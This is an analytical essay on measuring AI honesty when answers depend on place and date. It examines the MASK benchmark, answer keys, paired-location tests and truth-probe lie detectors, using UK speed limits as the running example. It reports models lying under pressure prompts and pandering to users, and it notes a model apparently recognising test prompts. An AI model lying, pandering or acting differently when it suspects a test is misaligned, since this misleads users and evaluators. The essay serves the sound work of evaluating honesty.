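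Giving every answer becomes less attractive as the list grows. If each additional figure adds a penalty of 0.1, a list of 11 places has the same penalty as asking, and a longer list has a higher one. Some answers also take much longer to read than a speed limit. If the rules on rental deposits take a paragraph per country, and each additional paragraph adds a penalty of 0.6, the model should give both answers for two countries but ask if there are three. The calculation assumes that users pick the right line from a list and can say which country they mean. Either assumption may be wrong, particularly for someone who has just moved.

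These numbers are invented, and changing them moves the thresholds. The share of users who overlook the label probably matters most, and the audits didn't measure it. If everybody overlooked the label, the labelled answer would be no better than the bare one.

The two possible mistakes may also do different amounts of harm. A driver who believes the limit is 30 in Wales may get a fine or hit a pedestrian, while one who believes it is 20 in England only drives slowly. Suppose the first mistake does 20 units of harm and the second does 2. If the model can give only one number, the expected harm is 0.3 × 20 = 6 for "30" and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for "20". A model that minimized only expected harm would answer "20", even though it assigns a higher probability to 30.

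Under the best-estimate rule, that answer would be dishonest. But the model can give cautious advice without asserting a limit it thinks is probably wrong: "Keep to 20 until you see a sign. The limit is 30 if you're in England."

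## Checking honesty when the answer depends on the user's location

Under the best-estimate rule, a model should say what it believes about the place a question most likely concerns. To check this, a tester has to find out what the model believes about that place. MASK, a widely used honesty test, has a method for finding out what a model believes, but it can fail when the answer varies from place to place.

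### How MASK works

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent of causing a receiver to believe the statement is true. They treat a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing is pressing it to lie, as long as its answers to related questions agree. Each of their 1,500 items centres on a *proposition* with something to fill in, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Most items have three steps:

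1. *Pressure.* The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the proposition. For the poverty rate, the prompt might ask for a press statement on behalf of an official who wants the figure to look low.
2. *Belief.* Separately, with no instructions except "You are a helpful assistant", the model answers a neutral question about the proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two related questions. If the answers conflict, it counts as having no belief.
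3. *Comparison.* Another model, acting as judge, reduces each reply to a value for the proposition. Software then compares the statement made under pressure, *S*, with the belief, *B*. If they differ, the statement is a lie.

In about a quarter of the items, the pressure prompt tells the model the relevant fact, so the neutral questions are unnecessary.

The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), the share of items on which the model does not lie. Comparing *B* with the truth gives a separate accuracy score.

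### What the scores mean

Grok 2 lied on 63 per cent of the items, GPT-4o on 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6 per cent. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted an item as a lie if the model lied in any run, GPT-4o's rate rose to 63 per cent and Claude's to 42 per cent. They also labelled 150 examples by hand to check the automatic judge, and their labels matched its verdicts 86.4 per cent of the time.

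A model can avoid lying without being candid. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied on 13 per cent of the items but was explicitly honest on only 14 per cent. On the rest, it evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Its honesty score was therefore 87 per cent, higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73 per cent, although Claude was explicitly honest more than three times as often. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to lie more. The trend weakened when they left out items on which a model had no belief.

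Some later models do much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private items, Claude Sonnet 4 in "thinking" mode has an honesty score of 95 per cent, and the top score is about 96. In one researcher's tests of seven newer models, previewed in *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, most still fit the old trend, but two were much more honest than it predicts. Developers can also raise the score by altering a model's activations. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering raised the honesty score of Llama 3.3 70B from 54 to as much as 81 per cent.

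At least one company, xAI, has tied its safety policy to such scores. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) uses MASK to measure how often the model lies. According to the critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company set a limit of 50 per cent and then released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI explained that it didn't expect people to use that model widely as a general assistant.

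Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that every "lie" in MASK is an attempt to deceive. In one item, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. A false statement in such a reply may be part of a role, like an actor's line on stage, rather than a lie. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would.

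Ren and colleagues tried to check this by asking GPT-4o, outside its role, whether it had just lied. Its answers matched MASK's verdicts 83.6 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-4o could tell its statements were false, but weaker evidence that it intended to deceive, because an actor can also tell when their lines are false.

### When the two prompts concern different places

The rest of this section is original analysis, except where it cites a source. It is about how to design tests, and the models in its examples are imaginary.

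MASK derives its neutral question from the proposition and always asks it with the same system prompt. If only the pressure prompt names the place, the neutral question and the pressure prompt can have different indices. The poverty item avoids this because it names the country and the year. Ren and colleagues also tried to set their scenarios in years that the models' training data covers. But someone who extended MASK to local law could easily leave the place out of the proposition.

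Suppose a model has learned both the English and the Welsh speed limits. In the pressure prompt, it works for a taxi firm in Cardiff whose managers want drivers to believe they can go faster. A driver asks for the default limit on lit streets. The neutral question is about "the default limit on a lit street" and doesn't name a country, and the model gives the English limit.

| Answer to the driver | Neutral question | Belief recorded | Test's verdict | Correct verdict |
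|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20", sincerely | Names no place | 30 | Lie | Honest |
| "30", to please the firm | Names no place | 30 | Honest | Lie |
| "20", sincerely | Wales, today | 20 | Honest | Honest |
| "30", to please the firm | Wales, today | 20 | Lie | Lie |

Dates cause the same problem. Suppose an insurer asks what the speed limit was at the site of a collision in Cardiff in June 2023, and the model truthfully answers "30". That answer will look like a lie if we compare it with the model's answer to a neutral question about the current Welsh limit.

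Repeating the neutral question doesn't help. If the model assumes England every time, its answers will be consistent. If it assumes England twice and Wales once, it counts as having no belief, so nothing it tells the driver can count as a lie. A model that answers the neutral question well, with "30 in England, 20 in Wales", may also have no recorded belief, since the judge is looking for a single number.

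We can estimate the effect on a model's score. Let *L* be the share of items on which the model really lies, and let *m* be the share with mismatched indices. Suppose that on every mismatched item the verdict comes out backwards, as in the first two rows of the table. The measured rate of lying is then

(1 − *m*)*L* + *m*(1 − *L*) = *L* + *m*(1 − 2*L*)

If a tenth of the items are mismatched, a model that never lies has a measured lying rate of 10 per cent, and one that lies 60 per cent of the time has a measured rate of 58 per cent. The mismatch narrows the gap between them from 60 points to 48.

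The fix is to write the place and date into the proposition, so that the pressure prompt and the neutral question both include them. The neutral question becomes "What is the default speed limit on a lit street in Wales today?", with today's date supplied. It should not mention the taxi firm or what its managers want, because that would make it no longer neutral.

A prompt can change what a model believes even when the indices match. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They argue that the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, a neutral question asked without that prompt would not reveal what Gemini believed when it made the claim. For the taxi firm, a memo announcing that ministers had scrapped the 20 mph limit could change the model's belief in the same way. For this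 reason, Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that present new evidence.

The repaired test also can't show whether a model chooses the place honestly, because the tester chooses it. To check that, we would have to remove the pressure, give the model the driver's clues about location, and ask which country the driver probably means.

MASK would also miss a bare "30" if the model meant England and knew the driver would take it to mean Wales. It tests for explicit falsehoods, not omissions. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, the benchmark's creators say they mark lies of omission as evasion, which doesn't lower the honesty score.

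### Why one fixed answer rewards guessing

A test of accuracy needs an *answer key*, a list of the answers that count as correct. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, largely from school, professional and licensing exams in 86 countries. They sorted the questions into four types:

- *Region-agnostic*: the answer is the same everywhere, as in mathematics.
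- *Region-conditional*: the same question has different answers in different places. Speed limits and voting ages belong here.
- *Region-anchored*: the question is about one place and has a fixed, widely documented answer, such as the name of a capital.
- *Region-embedded*: the question is about one place and has a fixed answer that mostly local sources record, such as the name of a folk instrument.

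GPT-5.5 assigned the types. To check its labels, two people also labeled 100 questions. They agreed on 76, and GPT-5.5 gave the same label on 68 of those. The boundaries between types are therefore usable but far from sharp.

The test prompt tells the model which country each question comes from, so INCLUDE-2.0 measures whether a model knows the local answer, not which place it would assume. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 76 per cent of the region-conditional questions correctly in their original languages, but only 68 per cent in English translation. Translation lowered its score by 1 point on region-agnostic questions and by 6 points on region-embedded questions, which have no competing answer from another country. English wording may have drawn the model towards the law of English-speaking countries on the region-conditional questions, but that would not explain the 6-point drop. Local facts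 may be harder to recall in English, or the translations may have lost some of the meaning.

An answer key that also listed other countries' answers could help separate these explanations. If a model's wrong choice for Kenya is the right one for Britain, it has probably used the wrong country's law. If the choice is wrong everywhere, the model probably doesn't know the answer.

The region-conditional type also includes questions about disputed history, religion and politics. Romanou and colleagues warn that scoring such questions against one option rewards answers that match a single authority's view. An answer key should therefore record an official account of a border dispute as the position of that country's examiners, not as a fact.

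Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found related problems in a set of factual questions, or "probes", meant to estimate the size of models. Li audited 557 questions based on Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. Some answers were out of date. For example, Wikidata still placed Roku's headquarters in Los Gatos, California, although the streaming company had moved to San Jose in 2019. Other questions didn't specify a place, such as "In what year was Putnam founded?", which could be about any of several towns. A third group had answers that named only one country for disputed territory, such as a cape in Crimea and a cay in the Spratly Islands.

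Of Li's 119 changes, 64 added a country or region to the question, 51 replaced the question, and only 4 corrected a fact. Some questions with corrected answers turned out to be much easier than they had seemed, because models had been marked wrong for giving the right answer. The database's reliability also depended on the kind of fact. In Li's checks against the web, every answer about where a river ends was right, but only a quarter of the answers about company headquarters, which change more often, were right.

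Li's scoring gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same mark, 0. This may be reasonable for estimating how much a model has stored, but it would encourage bad answers to questions with a missing index. Suppose the key for "What is the default limit on a lit street?" is simply "30", and the model assigns a 70 per cent probability to the question being about England. By the model's own estimate, a bare "30" scores 0.7 on average, while asking which country the user means scores 0. Even if a wrong answer lost 2 marks, guessing would still average 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1. Asking would score higher only if the penalty exceeded about 2.33 marks. A strict grader might also reject "30 in England, 20 in Wales" because it doesn't match the key.

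### A key with places and dates

A better key gives each answer a place and a validity period:

| Place | In force from | In force until | Default limit | Last checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1984 | Still in force | 30 mph | December 2026 |
| Wales | 1984 | 16 September 2023 | 30 mph | December 2026 |
| Wales | 17 September 2023 | Still in force | 20 mph | December 2026 |

The grader, which can be a person or a model, splits each reply into claims and matches each claim to a row in the key. "30 in England, 20 in Wales" contains two correct claims. "20 in England" is wrong, even though 20 appears in the key. A reply of just "20" matches one row but leaves out the place, so the grader marks it as unlabelled, a category that the usual right-or-wrong scheme lacks.

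The key can also show when a model should ask for more information. If the rows that fit the question give different answers, the model deserves credit for asking where the user is. If they all give the same answer, asking wastes the user's time. Whoever sets the marks for an unlabelled answer or a request for more information should base them on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

The "last checked" column matters because an entry marked "still in force" may be out of date if the law has changed since that check. If ministers abolish the Welsh default in 2027 and nobody updates the key, a model with newer information will lose marks for a correct answer, as models did on Li's outdated questions. Correct answers can also lose marks when the key omits a place. This key has no row for Scotland, so the grader should set aside a claim about Scotland instead of marking it wrong.

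For disputed territory, the key needs separate rows for who controls the place and who claims it. The cape in Crimea would have Russia in the row for control and both Russia and Ukraine in the row for claims. A model could then earn full marks without taking a side.

None of this shows whether a model believes what it says. A model that gives the correct Welsh limit by luck gets the same mark as one that has learned it, and a model that lists every country in the answer key gets full marks even though few users would want to read such a long reply. The second problem is easy to fix by taking off marks for places the user has clearly ruled out.

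### Changing only the user's location

We can extend the earlier check for pandering by asking each question twice and changing only where the user says she is. What should happen depends on the question:

- *Varying facts.* The question is about the user's own location, as in "What number do I call for an ambulance?" The answer should change.
- *Fixed facts.* The question names its place and date, or the answer is the same everywhere, as in "Which country first put a person in space?" The answer should stay the same.
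- *Disputed claims.* The two users live in countries that disagree, and the facts they receive should be the same.

For varying facts, we choose only questions that have different answers in the two places, so we don't need LocQA's correction for shared answers.

Suppose the test has 20 pairs of each type. In every varying pair, one user is in the United States and the other is elsewhere. A varying or fixed pair passes if both answers are correct, and a disputed pair passes if the model tells both users the same facts. Consider three imaginary models:

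- *Always US* ignores the user's location. It uses American facts when a question names no place, and gives everyone the American government's position on disputes. It answers other questions correctly.
- *Well scoped* uses the location properly, but it doesn't know the local answer in two of the varying pairs and gets one fixed fact wrong.
- *Pandering* knows every local answer, but tells users what they would like to hear. It changes its answer in the 8 fixed pairs that touch on national pride, and supports each user's government in every dispute.

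| Model | Single answers correct, varying facts | Varying pairs passed | Fixed pairs passed | Disputed pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always US | 20 of 40 (50%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Well scoped | 38 of 40 (95%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Pandering | 40 of 40 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |

The pandering model would come first in a test of only varying facts, and the always-US model would come first in a test of only fixed facts and disputes, with 100 per cent against 97.5 per cent for the well-scoped model. Averaging all three types puts the well-scoped model first at 95 per cent, but gives the always-US model 67 per cent, which looks respectable even though that model never adapts to the user. It is better to report the three scores separately.

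The always-US model passes every disputed pair because we check only whether it gives both users the same answer, and it gives both the same one-sided answer. To detect the one-sidedness, we also have to compare its answers with the rows for control and claims in the key.

Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so some pairs will differ by chance. We can measure how often this happens by running pairs in which nothing changes. If the facts differ in 15 per cent of disputed pairs when the location changes and in 12 per cent when it doesn't, the location probably explains only about 3 percentage points. A difference that small would be impossible to detect with 20 pairs, so a real test would need hundreds.

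Failing a varying pair doesn't prove dishonesty. Suppose a model tells a user in Cardiff that the limit is 30 mph. If it also answers "30" when we ask neutrally about Wales by name, it probably hasn't learned the change. If it answers "20", it has the right figure but didn't use it, perhaps only because it failed to apply what it knows about the user. Miao and colleagues found this kind of failure in models choosing units of measurement.

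We can test for lying by adding the kind of pressure MASK uses. Suppose a model normally tells the Cardiff user "20" but says "30" when the taxi firm wants a higher figure. The change has nothing to do with Welsh law, so if the model still answers "20" to the neutral question about Wales, we have good evidence that it lied. We don't have that evidence if it says "30" with or without the pressure.

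The test covers only locations that users state. A model might respond properly to "I'm in Cardiff" but still assume a country from the user's language, or behave differently when an app supplies the location without the user mentioning it. It might also recognise the pairs as a test, as Gemini apparently did with MASK's prompts, and answer more carefully than usual.

### Truth probes as lie detectors

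If a truth probe could show whether a model represents its own statement as false, testers might not need a neutral question. Researchers are working on such detectors. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes a July 2026 contest in which 19 teams tried to build the best lie detector for AI models.

A probe trained on sentences labelled only "true" or "false" could repeat both errors from the taxi example. If it has learned to respond to the most common figure in the training text, it will classify an honest "20" in Cardiff as false and a dishonest "30" as true.

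Labels by place would use sets of four sentences, all about March 2024:

- "In England, the default is 30 mph." (true)
- "In Wales, the default is 20 mph." (true)
- "In England, the default is 20 mph." (false)
- "In Wales, the default is 30 mph." (false)

Each country appears in one true sentence and one false one, and so does each figure. A linear probe, the usual kind, therefore can't succeed by responding to the country and the figure separately. To see why, let *x* be 0 for England and 1 for Wales, and let *y* be 0 for 30 mph and 1 for 20 mph. Suppose the probe computes *ax* + *by* + *c* and answers "true" when the result is positive. The four sentences then require, in order:

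- *c* > 0
- *a* + *b* + *c* > 0
- *b* + *c* < 0
- *a* + *c* < 0

Adding the first two gives *a* + *b* + 2*c* > 0, and adding the last two gives *a* + *b* + 2*c* < 0, so no choice of *a*, *b* and *c* satisfies both. If a linear probe classifies all four sentences correctly, the model's activations must already contain something that combines the country with the figure.

That could be truth at a place, but it could also be which words tend to occur together, since "Wales" and "20 mph" appear together in many news stories. To help distinguish these, we can add negated sentences such as "In Wales, the default is not 20 mph", which still pairs "Wales" with "20 mph" but is false. We can also train the probe on other subjects and vary the dates, as in the test proposed earlier. Because supplied text can shift truth directions, some of the sentences should appear in conversations like the ones where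 testers plan to use the probe.

The labels for a lie detector also have to reflect what the model believes. Smith and colleagues point out that a detector should look for *known* falsehoods, because a sincerely mistaken model has no hidden knowledge. Labelling honest errors as lies would teach the probe to detect mistakes rather than lies. Testers would therefore still need to ask the neutral question, with its place and date, to produce the labels.

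Even a perfect probe of this kind would pass "The limit in England is 30 mph" when the model says it to mislead a driver in Cardiff, because the model believes the sentence. The probe evaluates only the sentence and misses the model's choice to answer about England, which is what makes the answer deceptive.
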